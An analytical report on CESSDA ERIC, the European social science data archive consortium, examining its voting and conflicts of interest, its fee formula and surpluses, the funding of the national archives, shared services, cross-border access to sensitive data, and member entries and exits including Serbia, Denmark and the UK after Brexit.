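Ministries and research councils act for the members, but people from the national archives fill some of the seats. The delegate list in the 2025 annual report shows that at least 13 of the 22 current members had someone from their national archive, or from the institute that runs it, in their delegation during the year. For 11 of these countries, the same person was also a delegate to the Forum. Germany's delegates, for example, included an official from the research ministry and Katrin Weller of GESIS, who also sat in the Forum. Other countries, such as Ireland,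 Croatia and North Macedonia, sent only officials.

In most of the 13 countries' delegations, an official from a ministry, research council or funding agency served alongside the archive's representative, but Greece and Portugal sent delegates only from archives, universities or research centres. The statutes do not specify what happens if a country's two delegates disagree on how to cast its single vote.

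The people who lead the Assembly have similar ties. Helena Laaksonen, who chaired it for two terms until late 2024, directs the Finnish archive. Her successor, Matthias Reiter-Pázmándy, is an official in the Austrian ministry responsible for research but also sits on the Austrian archive's steering board (CESSDA, 2025). The Vice-Chair, Vigdis Kvalheim, is a director at Sikt, the agency that serves as Norway's service provider.

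The formal separation was even weaker at first. The 2017 statutes listed the Greek archive network and the Swiss centre FORS as both service provider and representing entity, so in each country the same institution acted for the country and supplied the service. By 2025 Switzerland had moved the representing role to a government secretariat, while Greece had added a secretariat and kept the archive network as a second representing entity.

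### Archives voting on rules for archives

An archive employee who sits in the Assembly helps decide what archives must do, which archives qualify, and what work the hub will plan with them. The Assembly also supervises the Director, who reports on how well the archives perform. An archive has an interest in easy rules, lenient responses to failures, and work plans that suit its own projects.

There is still a good case for having these people there. An official responsible for many research facilities is unlikely to know whether a new metadata requirement would take a small archive a week or a year to meet. The archives also have to carry out whatever the Assembly adopts, and they might not follow even good rules if they had no part in the decision. The planners of 2010 had the same worry when they wrote opt-outs into their draft.

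The voting rules limit the danger to some extent. If all 13 delegations with archive staff voted as their archives wished, they would have a simple majority, even with every member voting. They could then adopt the operational rules for archives or approve a service provider. They could not pass a work plan or a general policy on their own, since that takes 15 votes, but they could easily block one. The archives' basic obligations are in an annex to the statutes, so weakening them would take two-thirds of the votes and then a Commission procedure.

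Such a bloc is unlikely, because each country holds the vote and its delegation usually includes an official. Ministries and research councils also fund their national archives, so they can overrule an archive that uses the country's vote for its own ends. This check is weakest where no official attends, and an official who knows little about the subject may simply follow the archive's advice.

Outside bodies also set some of the standards. CESSDA requires its archives to obtain CoreTrustSeal, a certificate for trustworthy data repositories, and more than half had it by the end of 2025. The Assembly does not award the certificate, but it can decide how to treat an archive that lacks one.

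The weakest point is the rule on abstaining from one's own case. A member loses its vote when the Assembly decides on that member's withdrawal or expulsion, but the statutes contain no matching rule for decisions about an archive. If the Assembly considered withdrawing its approval of an archive as a service provider, the country that designated the archive could vote, and a member of the archive's own staff could cast that vote. The archives also have a say in how they are assessed, since the Director must consult the Forum before deciding how to carry out the assessments and who should do them.

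Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether any of this has affected a decision, because CESSDA reserves the Assembly's meetings for its members and the annual reports list the main decisions but not how each country voted. A small extension of the existing rule would stop a country from voting on the approval or assessment of its own archive, while keeping the archives' expertise in the Assembly.

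## Who pays for the hub, and who pays for the national archives?

Every member of CESSDA ERIC pays a yearly fee to the hub in Bergen under Article 18 of the statutes that CESSDA adopted in 2017. Under Article 3(5)(c), it must also fund its own archive well enough to meet CESSDA's requirements, such as the common metadata standard. The General Assembly sets the exact amount of each fee, but nobody sets an amount for the archives, because the statutes describe what an archive must be able to do and leave the cost to the country.

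### How the fee works

The fee is proportional to a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Norway, as host, and Germany instead make "special contributions", fixed sums written into Annex 3 of the statutes. The Assembly subtracts these from the total it wants to raise and divides the rest among the other countries by GDP, using World Bank figures in current US dollars for the latest year with data for all members.

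Annex 3 includes a worked example for 2016, when 16 countries were to pay €1,932,737 in total. Norway's €800,000 and Germany's €750,000 left €382,737 for the other 14, whose combined GDP was about 10.1 trillion dollars, so each of them was to pay about €38 per billion dollars of its GDP. The last column of the table below shows what each country would have paid if all 16 had split the whole sum in proportion to GDP.

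| Country | GDP in 2014 (billion USD) | Fee for 2016 | Fee if GDP alone decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 500 | €800,000 | about €67,000 |
| Germany | 3,853 | €750,000 | about €514,000 |
| United Kingdom | 2,942 | €111,096 | about €392,000 |
| France | 2,829 | €106,841 | about €377,000 |
| Netherlands | 870 | €32,836 | about €116,000 |
| Slovenia | 49 | €1,866 | about €6,600 |

Norway and Germany together paid 80 per cent of the total. Norway paid twelve times its share by GDP, and the other 14 countries each paid a little over a quarter of theirs.

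Germany paid somewhat less than its GDP-based share of the hub's common costs in 2016, which left Norway as the only country that subsidised the others. Of Germany's €750,000, €440,000 paid for CESSDA tasks that the German archive, GESIS, carried out under an agreement with the hub. The other €310,000 went towards common costs. Without the German tasks, the 2016 budget was about €1.49 million, and Germany's share of that by GDP would have been about €397,000.

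There is no minimum fee. Slovenia's €1,866 may not even have covered the cost of sending two delegates to the Assembly's meetings.

### What Norway and Germany pay now

The statutes kept the 2016 amounts for 2017 to 2019, with a smaller budget of €1.5 million planned from 2020. Norway would still pay €800,000 and the other countries €390,000 between them. Germany would pay only the €310,000 for general operation, and GESIS would provide services worth an estimated €440,000 in place of the rest of its contribution. The statutes limit the German payment to "2020 and 2021 only" and do not specify what follows. CESSDA's annual reports give only a total for all members, so the current special contributions are not public.

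In 2024 CESSDA received €1,990,959 in members' contributions, compared with the planned €1.5 million. If Norway and Germany had paid the amounts planned for 2020, the other countries would have paid about €881,000, more than twice the planned €390,000. If Germany had paid €750,000 again, the others would have paid about €441,000, which is close to the planned amount plus fees from countries that joined later. Germany therefore seems more likely to have returned to roughly its old contribution, though the accounts do not confirm it.

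### The hub's accounts

| Euros | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | 1,887,930 | 1,990,959 | 2,120,508 |
| Payroll | 477,308 | 619,401 | 763,218 |
| Other operating expenses | 860,962 | 672,964 | 576,813 |
| Correction of earlier errors | 300,222 | 0 | 0 |
| Result for the year | 239,950 | 785,442 | 799,277 |
| Cash at year end | 1,409,870 | 2,240,347 | 3,054,952 |
| Retained earnings at year end | 845,051 | 1,579,800 | 2,364,135 |

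The result also includes interest and currency gains and losses, which were small in 2025.

All the hub's operating income in 2024 came from members' contributions, although the hub takes part in many EU projects and the accounting principles in the same report say that revenues "consist mainly of grants and project revenues". EU grants are missing from income because the accountants instead subtract the cost of staff work on EU projects from the payroll. This deduction was €99,226 in 2024, about 14 per cent of staff costs, and €137,209 in 2023. The accountants may subtract other project costs in the same way without listing them, so EU funding is probably larger than these figures.

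The EU also pays part of its grants in advance, and the hub records this money as a debt until it has done the work. At the end of 2024 it held €722,448 in such advances. The hub had €3.05 million in the bank at the end of 2025, but not all of it was free to spend, because the hub also had €980,245 in short-term debts, which would normally include these advances.

The 2025 accounts have no notes, so outsiders cannot be certain how much of that year's income came from each source. If CESSDA used the same method as before, nearly all of the €2.12 million came from fees. Income rose by about €130,000 from 2024. Lithuania's entry into CESSDA can explain almost none of that rise, since its fee in the 2016 example was €1,819.

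### Why the hub runs a surplus

The statutes bar the Assembly from budgeting for a deficit, but not for a surplus. The hub has run a surplus for at least three years. Excluding corrections of earlier errors, its spending has stayed at about €1.3 million a year while its income has grown. In 2025 the surplus was more than a third of income.

CESSDA presented the 2025 accounts as a sign of "stable operations" and gave no reason for the surplus. A comparison with the €1.5 million budget planned for 2020 onwards partly explains it. In 2024 the hub received about €491,000 more in contributions than that plan assumed and spent about €208,000 less, which together make up the operating surplus of €698,594. If Germany did go back to paying €440,000 for special tasks in cash, that would account for most of the extra income. It would then be unclear whether the hub still passes the money on to GESIS.

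Membership growth has probably added to the surplus too. Under Annex 3, a new member's fee increases the total without reducing other members' fees, and one more country adds little to the cost of running a catalogue.

### What the national archives live on

The best figures on the national archives' budgets come from a survey of CESSDA's members that Slovenian, Czech and Swedish archive staff ran between December 2021 and April 2022. *D8 Monitoring report on the organisation and funding of SPs in CESSDA* (Vipavc Brvar, Žibert and colleagues, 2023) gives yearly budgets for 20 archives. The mean was €1,633,672 but the median was only €280,750, because a few large institutions raise the mean.

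The largest figure, €10 million, appears to be for the whole Norwegian data centre NSD, now part of the agency Sikt. NSD had about 85 full-time posts, fewer than five of them for its work as CESSDA's service provider. Without NSD, the mean for the other 19 archives falls to about €1.2 million. Even that mean includes some budgets for whole institutes. The Swiss centre FORS, for example, runs large surveys as well as an archive.

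| Archive | Yearly budget reported | How the funding is renewed |
|---|---|---|
| FORS, Switzerland | €6.6 million | Four-year cycles |
| GESIS, Germany | €3.6 million | Open-ended, with a review every seven years |
| DANS, Netherlands | €3.5 million, plus over €2 million from projects | Permanent in principle, in cycles of four to five years |
| SND, Sweden | €3 million | Next period 2023 to 2026 |
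| FSD, Finland | €1 million, without projects | Four-year agreements |
| ADP, Slovenia | €250,000 | New application every six years |
| DASSI, Italy | €170,000 | Every year |
| TÁRKI, Hungary | €20,000 | Mainly projects |
| DCS, Serbia | €12,750 | Negotiated every year |
| MK DASS, North Macedonia | No national funding | Still negotiating with the ministry |

Not all archive funding comes from a ministry. The Swedish Research Council pays half of the basic funding of the Swedish National Data Service (SND), the University of Gothenburg pays a quarter, and eight other members of the Swedish consortium pay the rest. Universities or research institutes also supply many archives with offices, accountants and IT support, and budget figures often leave this support out.

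A small budget can be enough for a national archive. The Irish archive had €392,000 over five years from its research council and called this modest but suited to its limited work. The Croatian archive had €21,270 a year plus the salaries of two assistants and also considered its budget sufficient. But most archives wanted more money, and several of the smaller ones objected above all to short project grants. Data preservation has no end date, and an archive that must win a new grant every few years cannot promise to keep looking after the files it accepts today. The Belgian archive depended on project money that had just run out, and expected its staff to fall from 4.5 full-time posts to 2.5.

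Several things have changed since the survey. For example, CESSDA's 2025 report mentions increased support for the Slovak archive, and Serbia is no longer a member. No later set of comparable budgets seems to exist.

The hub's spending is equal to about 4 per cent of the archives' combined budgets. The 20 budgets add up to nearly €33 million, excluding the UK Data Service, which gave no total. The proportion is similar at ICOS, a network of carbon-monitoring stations that is also an ERIC, where the hub's share of the whole fell from 8 to 6 per cent between 2020 and 2024 (ICOS, 2025).

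The proportions are different for a small country. The hub had nine staff-years in 2024, compared with six full-time posts at the median archive, and its income was about seven times the median archive's budget. Slovakia's ministry paid a CESSDA fee of about €4,000 in 2020, when the institute that runs the Slovak archive was spending about €6,000 on the archive's half-time post. The fee is low for such a country because it is based on GDP, but the archive still has to meet the same technical requirements as GESIS, and much of that work costs the same however few data sets the archive holds.

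The hub could use its reserves to help, but a grant would be one more temporary project for an archive that needs permanent posts. It would also relieve the archive's government of a duty it accepted under Article 3(5)(c). Vipavc Brvar and colleagues concluded that most of the archives' financial problems need a national solution, and suggested that CESSDA help archives negotiate with their governments.

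A government can also underfund both the hub and its national facilities. When Denmark stopped supporting ICOS, the institutions that ran the Danish stations were left with a substantial deficit and withdrew stations by the end of 2023. Denmark also did not pay its hub fees in full. The hub responded by writing to the Danish science minister.

### Two large payers with one vote each

Norway and Germany probably still provide most of the hub's income, although they have only two votes and no veto.

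The fee formula protects Norway and Germany better than the voting rules do. Their special contributions are fixed sums, so the other members pay for any increase in the budget. With the 2016 figures, raising the total by €100,000 would have added 26 per cent to every other country's fee, and the United Kingdom alone would have paid €29,000 of the increase. The countries with most of the votes therefore have a reason to keep the budget down. To make Norway or Germany pay more, they would have to change the formula, which takes a two-thirds majority. An agreement with the hub also protects Germany by tying part of its money to work at GESIS.

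The larger danger is that one of the two leaves or insists on paying less. Losing Norway's contribution in 2016 would have removed 41 per cent of the fees. To replace it, the other countries apart from Germany would have had to pay about three times as much. The extra amount would have been minor for the small countries, but the United Kingdom and France would each have had to pay more than €300,000.

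CESSDA is in a much stronger position today. If Norway still pays €800,000, its contribution almost equals the 2025 surplus, so the hub could lose all of it and still roughly break even at current spending. If it lost Germany's €750,000 as well, its retained earnings would last about three years. The risk of losing large contributors may be a good reason to hold large reserves, although CESSDA has not given it as one.

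### Should the host pay more?

The usual argument for a host premium is that the host gains most from the hub. Norway's €800,000 is slightly more than the hub's entire payroll in 2025, and much of that payroll goes to people who live, spend and pay tax in Norway. In 2024 the hub also paid €80,796 in employment tax. A premium makes membership cheap for the other members, which matters because the network gains more from an additional country's data than from its fee. The statutes of the marine biology ERIC also provide for a "host premium" (EMBRC 2018).

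However, a premium this large ties the hub to one country's research budget and could make the hub expensive to move. A poorer country would struggle to bid for the seat if the other members expected it to match Norway's payment. The premium may also leave less money for the host's own archive. In the survey, the Norwegian archive reported no national funding for its CESSDA tasks and named low basic funding as its main obstacle. The Research Council of Norway, which represents the country in CESSDA, also provided that basic funding.

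Some ERICs limit how much any one country can pay. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 22 November 2013* (2013) caps each member of BBMRI-ERIC, a consortium of biobanks, at 25 per cent of all contributions. The other countries share the excess in proportion to GDP. If CESSDA had applied this rule in 2016, Norway and Germany would each have paid about €483,000, while the United Kingdom's fee would have risen to about €281,000 and Slovenia's to about €4,700. Slovenia could easily have afforded the increase, but the British and French research councils might have questioned paying two and a half times as much.

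It is fair for Norway to pay a premium for hosting the hub, but the premium is larger than the hub now needs. At the hub's current level of spending, the Assembly could cut Norway's contribution by several hundred thousand euros without raising anyone else's fee or causing a deficit. The hub would then depend less on its host.

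## What does the hub control, and what stays with the national archives?

The hub's budget pays for a shared data catalogue, several reference tools, training and six working groups. The national archives keep the data and, with the rights holders, decide who may use it. The archives also supply much of the labour for the shared services. Their staff chair all the working groups, and the Swiss archive FORS runs the newest service, a bank of survey questions.

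### The catalogue

The CESSDA Data Catalogue lets a researcher search many national archives at once, but it contains only descriptions of their data. Each archive describes its datasets in the format of the Data Documentation Initiative (DDI), an international standard for social science data. A description covers who collected the data, when and how, and on what terms other people can use them. The hub's software collects, or "harvests", these records from the archive's server. The data files never pass through the hub in Bergen, so a researcher has to get them from the archive on its terms.

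CESSDA (2022) requires every archive to offer its records for harvesting and to use common lists of terms, under a data access policy that the General Assembly approved in June 2022. The policy allows exceptions for old records that would take too much work to upgrade. Archives cannot share some records, such as the wording of certain psychological tests. If an archive withdraws a dataset, the dataset's record should stay, so that a reader who follows a citation can still learn what the data were.

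Other services can harvest the combined records from the hub, so an archive that supplies its records once can reach users well beyond CESSDA. The Dutch archive, DANS, is discussing with CESSDA whether to add records it gathers from other Dutch data providers, according to its *Highlights from last year's collaborations with CESSDA* (2026).

### The thesaurus, the vocabularies and the question bank

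The European Language Social Science Thesaurus (ELSST), which exists in fifteen languages, makes searches across languages possible. For version 6, in November 2025, the hub revised the terms for population topics such as cohabitation and civil partnerships, with advice from demographers. The Icelandic, Romanian and Swedish versions received no new translations in that release. The thesaurus lacks the national languages of five members (Croatia, Italy, North Macedonia, Portugal and Slovakia), but it exists in Spanish and Romanian, although neither Spain nor Romania is a member.

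The CESSDA Vocabulary Service holds shorter lists of standard terms, such as those for a study's topic or the software its files need. Archives can also manage their own lists there. The French archive, Progedo, plans to create some for concepts specific to French research.

The European Question Bank opened on 6 March 2026 with more than 5,000 survey questions. Someone designing a questionnaire can look up how earlier surveys worded a question and find the resulting data. CESSDA's 2022 access policy requires all archives to offer records to the question bank, but only the Slovenian, Swedish and Croatian archives had joined by the time CESSDA published its annual report for 2025. Most archives were evidently unable or unwilling to comply by then.

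### Training and working groups

The hub publishes two main guides. The Data Management Expert Guide, whose writing DANS led, teaches researchers how to look after their data. The Data Archiving Guide explains to archive staff how to run an archive, with examples of policies that member archives already use. The hub also takes on training in EU projects. In Infra4NextGen, a project that uses social science data to inform EU youth policy, the Austrian archive leads the training team, which includes staff from the Main Office and from the German and Slovenian archives.

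The working groups cover certification, artificial intelligence, data citation, sensitive data, technical compatibility, and Dataverse, the open-source software that many archives use to publish data. They mostly exchange experience and write guidance. DANS says that through CESSDA it can draw on the knowledge of 22 other archives. For a small archive with two or three employees, this may be more useful than the catalogue.

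### What an archive has to do

Annex 2 of the statutes sets out the archives' obligations. Many of them, such as offering catalogue records for harvesting and contributing to data harmonisation, resemble those on the planners' 2010 list. An archive must also follow the Open Archival Information System, an international reference model for preserving digital material, and meet CESSDA's requirements for a trustworthy repository.

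To enforce these duties, the hub signs a service level agreement with each archive, a contract setting out which services the archive will deliver and to what standard. Each archive is assessed every two or three years on whether it meets its obligations. An archive that fails can lose its approval as a service provider. In 2025 the Assembly ended Serbia's membership, partly over unmet obligations. The hub has no authority over an archive's budget, staff or choice of data, so it cannot fix a failing archive's problems itself.

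CESSDA requires its archives to hold the CoreTrustSeal certificate, and its working group on trust helps them obtain it. The group reads draft applications and writes evidence that several archives can reuse. This help began before the ERIC existed, when an EU-funded project supported all the archives towards certification and mapped their Annex 2 obligations (CESSDA, 2017). More than half of the archives now hold the certificate, and many others were preparing applications in 2025.

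The hub helps archives work towards certification, but an archive can remain a service provider for years without it. This is probably sensible, because the archives without the certificate are likely to be the ones with the least money, and expelling them would remove their countries' data from the catalogue without making the data any safer. However, researchers cannot infer from CESSDA membership alone that an archive meets the standard.

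The archives check one another on smaller matters. Staff from six of the consortium's institutions wrote a monitoring report on how well the archives follow CESSDA's advice on citing data (CESSDA, 2025). They collected the information in 2024, looked again at two of the recommendations in 2025, and proposed improvements. The report is advisory, and no single archive would have much reason to study the question across 22 countries.

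### Who may use the data

Under Article 14 of the statutes, data collected with public money should be open and free of charge for research unless national law, intellectual property or another compelling legal reason prevents it. The 2022 access policy is worded more generously. It says the data should be available to "anyone regardless of status, nation or type of use", whereas the ERIC regulation requires access only for researchers from EU member states and associated countries.

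The exceptions weaken this considerably. CESSDA gives the final decision on access to the "data owner", the person or organisation that holds the rights in a dataset. Each archive must have an agreement with the owner of each dataset, and can refuse access under that agreement without breaching the policy. The policy also accepts personal data, contracts, national security and commercial sensitivity as reasons to restrict access. Commercial users may get no access at all, and an archive can charge for extra services such as a supervised room. CESSDA assumes that each archive follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as its own country applies it, plus any further national privacy law.

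The 2016 policy had fourteen principles. The 2022 version has eight and leaves archives more room to follow their own countries' laws and practices, for example on licences. CESSDA said it wanted to concentrate on the areas where its own role is greatest, such as metadata and standards. The hub can therefore require a French archive to publish a description of a dataset, including the access conditions, but cannot require it to release the data.

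### One request across a border

Suppose that a researcher in Germany wants to use the British studies that have followed people born in 1958, in 1970 and around 2000, in the versions that show where each person lives. The UK Data Service restricts these versions, because a small area combined with a few other details could identify somebody. It keeps them in a trusted research environment, a secure system in which approved researchers can analyse data but cannot take copies away. The UK Data Service and GESIS connected their secure facilities in 2022. Lichtwardt and Wiltshire, in *Crossing borders without leaving*, describe the steps:

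1. The researcher applies to the UK Data Service for accreditation and for approval of the project.
2. After the project has been approved, the researcher takes an online course on working safely with such data and sits a test.
3. The UK Data Service sets up a folder for the project in its secure system.
4. The researcher books a visit to the Safe Room at GESIS in Cologne. GESIS confirms with the UK Data Service that the project is ready before it agrees a date.
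5. In the Safe Room, the researcher works on a computer that does little more than display a session on the British server. The data stay in Britain.
6. The UK Data Service checks the results and releases those that could not identify anyone.

The British side therefore vets both the researcher and the project. In the first test of the connection, the project needed approval from the data access committee of the Centre for Longitudinal Studies, the British centre responsible for the three cohorts. The researcher also signed the UK Data Service's user agreement, and his employer in Heidelberg countersigned it. GESIS checked only that he had been approved, and supervised the room.

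British rules determine whether the researcher gets access, because the data and the archive responsible for them are in Britain. EU data protection law probably also applies to what the researcher does in Cologne. The two archives set out their own duties in a contract. *Framework and contract for international data use agreements* provides a template for it, adapted from an older contract between the UK Data Service and a German employment research institute.

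The hub in Bergen has no role in any of the six steps. It does not approve the researcher or sign the contracts, and CESSDA's status as an ERIC does not affect which law applies. The hub contributed earlier, as a lead partner with GESIS in the part of the EU project that built the connection.

### What the tests found

A researcher in Cologne and another in Britain tested the connection on 1 April 2022. Wiltshire, Voronin and Lichtwardt (2022), in *Tested connections between partners with live data and researcher projects*, report that both could log in, run a first analysis and request their results. The problems were small. The researcher in Cologne, a data manager at the German Cancer Research Centre who was studying vaccine hesitancy, found that some files he had requested were missing at first and that the backslash key did not work unless he changed the language settings. It was also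 unclear whether he already counted as an accredited researcher, even though he had used British restricted data before. The researcher in Britain, who was studying wages in Germany, found the application easy but reported a very long wait for results.

These conditions were favourable, since both researchers had years of experience with secure data and the support and IT staff of both archives stood by all day. The first ordinary users came in September 2022. Two researchers at Oxford had applied to travel to Cologne to use German data on how terrorism affects immigrants' children, and they worked for a week at the University of Essex instead. They were pleased with the visit. Lichtwardt and Wiltshire mention further interest since then but give no number of users.

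The connection saves researchers a journey abroad, but approval in one country does not count in the other. Someone comparing British and German regions would have to complete both application procedures.

### How far shared access to sensitive data has come

Such connections are older than CESSDA ERIC, but they have spread slowly. The German employment research institute opened an access point in the United States in 2004, and six data centres from France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom formed the International Data Access Network in 2018. Wiltshire, Lichtwardt and Bishop (2024), in *Building human networks to drive forward innovations in international data access*, say that single institutions or pairs of institutions have done most of this work. National statistical institutes usually have no mandate to invest in access from abroad, and national archives have other priorities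 and little money.

Agreements between pairs of archives do not scale well. Directly connecting every pair among 22 national archives would take 231 agreements, even with a good template.

In 2025 the UK Data Service and GESIS began testing an alternative in EOSC-ENTRUST, an EU project to link secure research environments. They moved data into SANE, a third party's secure system that the Dutch organisation SURF had until then offered only in the Netherlands. If many archives used one such system, each would need an agreement with its operator rather than with the other archives. But the data leave the archive, so it must first confirm that the law, the owner's terms and the consent of the people surveyed all allow the transfer. GESIS ran its pilot from September to November 2025. CESSDA described it as successful but did not report how many people or datasets took part. The British pilot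 was still under way when CESSDA wrote its annual report.

Most archives are much further behind. In her Paris talk *Introducing the opportunities and challenges of sensitive data in the social sciences*, Wolff-Boenisch (2025) said that national archives can handle data that can be sufficiently anonymised, but often lack the infrastructure for sensitive data. She named legal restrictions, limited funding and a shortage of trained staff as obstacles. Foreign researchers may also need a link to a university in the country that holds the data. She also suggested synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. They are useful for teaching, but she presented them as a complement to secure environments, not a replacement.

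CESSDA's Sensitive Data Working Group, led by Deborah Wiltshire of GESIS, worked in 2025 on guidance for archives that want to build a secure environment, and applied for funding for a project on anonymising text. For 2026 and 2027 it planned another survey of the archives, a webinar and a larger funding proposal. The announcement for *Workshop 3* (2026), at CESSDA's anniversary conference in June 2026, still included the question of which technical models showed the greatest promise. Shared access to sensitive data therefore works between a few well-equipped archives, but CESSDA as a whole is still choosing a method.

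### What the figures measure

The hub collects yearly figures from its own office and the archives. CESSDA's *Measuring what matters* (2025) covers 2020 to 2024 and follows an ESFRI framework. CESSDA (2026) published the main results in January 2026, and the figure for deliveries comes from a July 2026 CESSDA news item.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 41,000 primary digital objects by 2024 | Datasets, each with its description, documentation and a permanent identifier | How large or useful each one is |
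| 575,000 datasets delivered | Presumably each download or other transfer to a user | The period, and what users did with the data |
| 459,000 registered users by 2024 | Presumably accounts at the archives | How many are active, and how many people have more than one |
| Nearly 600 training sessions in 2024 | Sessions with 14,000 participants in total | What the participants learned |

A "primary digital object" can be a single opinion poll or a file that combines almost forty years of the German General Social Survey. People who register with several archives may be counted more than once as registered users, while people who download open data without registering, which some archives allow, are not counted. The Finnish archive, FSD, has about 2,200 datasets and just over 7,000 registered users. That is about 5 per cent of CESSDA's datasets but less than 2 per cent of its users, so a few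 large archives probably account for most registered users.

CESSDA has published two growth rates for the same objects over the same years, 26 per cent in its annual report and 36 per cent in its January news item. The first implies that the archives held about 32,500 objects in 2020, and the second implies about 30,100. The archives held about 38,000 in 2022, according to CESSDA's *Top 5 Key Performance Indicators (2020-2022)* (2025), so on either figure most of the growth came in the first two years. CESSDA warns in the same brief that differences between archives and over time make the numbers "indicative rather than strictly comparable". The pandemic also affected those years.

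Nobody outside the consortium seems to have checked the figures. A bigger problem is that they measure the archives' output and give little evidence of the hub's contribution. The archives had collected and supplied data for decades before CESSDA became an ERIC in 2017, and the series begins only in 2020, so it cannot be used to compare the years before and after. Even with older figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of the ERIC from that of funder and journal rules that now require researchers to share their data.

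There are reasons to think the hub adds something. No single archive would build a catalogue of other countries' data, and DANS credits CESSDA's standards with helping it to harmonise Dutch records. But a joint portal and common standards already existed in some form under the old network, and DANS is a founding partner describing its own project. The strongest case for the ERIC is that its permanent staff and yearly fees made the portal and standards easier to maintain, but the published numbers do not measure this.

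Figures on cross-border use would be a closer measure. CESSDA could report how many datasets went to users in another country, and how many of those users found the data through the shared catalogue. About a fifth of the Finnish archive's downloads go through its English-language pages, which hints at use from abroad, but some of those users may well be in Finland.

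## What happens when a country joins, leaves, fails its duties or is outside the EU?

CESSDA deals with its archives through the countries that designated them, so a country can lose its membership over a serious failure by its archive. Articles 5 and 6 of the statutes contain the membership rules. A country joins if two-thirds of the votes cast in the General Assembly are in favour. It cannot leave in the first four years without special permission, and after that it must give six months' notice. The Assembly can also expel a member by a two-thirds majority.

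The Assembly votes on whether a country may join, but it could hardly turn away an EU country that accepted the usual duties and offered a suitable archive. EU states and associated countries have the right to join any ERIC on fair and reasonable terms.

Other ERICs have chosen different rules. The European Social Survey, which surveys attitudes across Europe every two years, has been an ERIC with its seat in London since 2013. The table compares CESSDA's rules with those in the European Social Survey (2024) statutes.

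| Step | CESSDA ERIC | European Social Survey ERIC |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Two-thirds of votes cast | Simple majority |
| Leaving | Six months' notice, after the first four years | At least 24 months' notice, effective at the end of a two-year survey cycle |
| Expulsion | Two-thirds of votes cast | Two-thirds, after a serious breach such as two years of unpaid fees |
| Winding up | Two-thirds of votes cast | Three-quarters of members present and voting |

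A country that gives notice to the survey just after a cycle has begun may have to stay, and keep paying, for almost four years. The survey plans its fieldwork in two-year rounds, so it needs to know in advance which countries will take part. CESSDA's hub is small and has reserves, so it can cope when a country leaves at short notice, though losing Norway or Germany would be harder.

The survey's assembly can also decide by a simple majority to suspend a country's voting rights instead of expelling it, and can restore them once the country has fixed the problem. In the meantime, the country can take part as an observer.

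### Lithuania and Switzerland join

Lithuania joined on 17 June 2025, eight years after the ERIC was founded without it. Its service provider is the data archive at Kaunas University of Technology, and the Research Council of Lithuania pays for the membership and related activities, according to CESSDA. Lithuania's two delegates to the Assembly come from the ministry and the university that runs the archive.

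Switzerland took longer to become a full member because of its own law. It helped to found CESSDA in 2017 but could join only as an observer. In December 2022 the Swiss parliament adopted a legal framework that allowed full membership of ERICs, which let the government apply to CESSDA and five others. The Assembly admitted Switzerland unanimously on 8 June 2023, according to *Switzerland Becomes Full Member of CESSDA ERIC*, a Czech notice on vyzkumne-infrastruktury.cz.

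An observer can pay more than a full member. In February 2024 Switzerland was still an observer in the European Social Survey, with no vote, and its yearly contribution was €99,194, more than Sweden paid as a full member.

### Serbia loses its membership

The Assembly ended Serbia's membership on 27 November 2025, which left 22 members. CESSDA said this was because Serbia had not met its obligations under the statutes, including the archive's duties in Annex 2, and because there had been no regular exchange between Serbia and the rest of the consortium. The Assembly called the decision a loss for CESSDA and for Serbian researchers. It offered to keep in contact and said Serbia could rejoin once conditions had improved.

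The lack of contact probably mattered a lot. Other archives also fall short of some requirements, such as certification or supplying records to the question bank, but their countries are still members. An archive that stays in touch can agree a plan and get help from the working groups.

Money was probably part of the problem too. The Serbian archive, on which CESSDA depended, had reported one of the smallest budgets in the consortium. Yet in February 2024 Serbia was also a member of the European Social Survey at the minimum fee of €25,000, so the government was willing to spend about twice the archive's reported budget on one international membership.

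Expelling Serbia protects the consortium's standards but does not help build a working archive there. Serbian researchers can presumably still search the public catalogue, since CESSDA's access policy does not depend on nationality. But their archive has lost its place in the Forum, and Serbia has lost its vote in the Assembly.

### Denmark disappears from the list

Denmark's departure is much harder to explain. It was a founding member in 2017, and its data archive had belonged to the old network since 1976. In an interview with CESSDA (2020) at the start of that year, the Danish National Archives, which had absorbed the data archive, still described their work as Denmark's service provider. By 2023 Denmark was no longer on the list of members.

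CESSDA does not seem to have published a date or reason for Denmark's departure. Founding members had to stay for four years, until June 2021, so Denmark probably left between then and 2023, unless the Assembly let it leave earlier.

The fee is unlikely to have been the main reason Denmark left. The Netherlands, whose economy is more than twice as large, paid only €32,836 in 2016. The cost of meeting CESSDA's technical requirements may have mattered more, or Denmark may have been cutting back on shared infrastructure. It stopped supporting the carbon-monitoring network ICOS in the same period, and it does not appear among the European Social Survey's members in 2024, but this evidence doesn't prove why it left CESSDA.

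Denmark's exit probably had a modest effect on Danish data. The files were always in Denmark, under Danish rules, and the hub had never decided who could use them. The exit ended the archive's duty to offer its records to the shared catalogue and to follow CESSDA's standards. A foreign researcher may therefore find it harder to discover a Danish survey, but should still be able to request it from the Danish National Archives. CESSDA does not appear to have said what happened to the Danish records it had already collected.

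### How the United Kingdom stayed

On 29 March 2017, ten weeks before the Commission founded CESSDA ERIC, the United Kingdom gave notice that it would leave the EU. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/995* (2017) states that, subject to any withdrawal agreement, the decision "only applies until the United Kingdom ceases to be a Member State".

The sensible reading of the Commission's decision is that after Brexit it would cease to bind the United Kingdom, one of the countries it was addressed to. British membership would then need some other basis. Read literally, the decision would have ceased to provide a legal basis for the whole of CESSDA ERIC on the day of Brexit. The Commission can hardly have intended this, since the operative articles contain no end date, and CESSDA carried on.

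Article 9 of the regulation already allowed any non-EU country to be a member. In December 2018 Claire Perry, the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that there was "no legal reason" why the United Kingdom could not continue, provided it met the conditions for third countries (Hansard's *Draft European Research Infrastructure Consortium (Amendment) (EU Exit) Regulations 2018* (2018)). The United Kingdom then belonged to 12 ERICs and paid them about £1.6 million a year, not counting a much larger sum for the neutron source in Sweden.

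British law also had to keep recognising ERICs. The UK Government's *The European Research Infrastructure Consortium (Amendment) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* deleted the articles on founding and supervising an ERIC from the British version of the regulation, but kept the article on legal personality. An ERIC therefore keeps its legal capacity in the United Kingdom, although the United Kingdom cannot found one.

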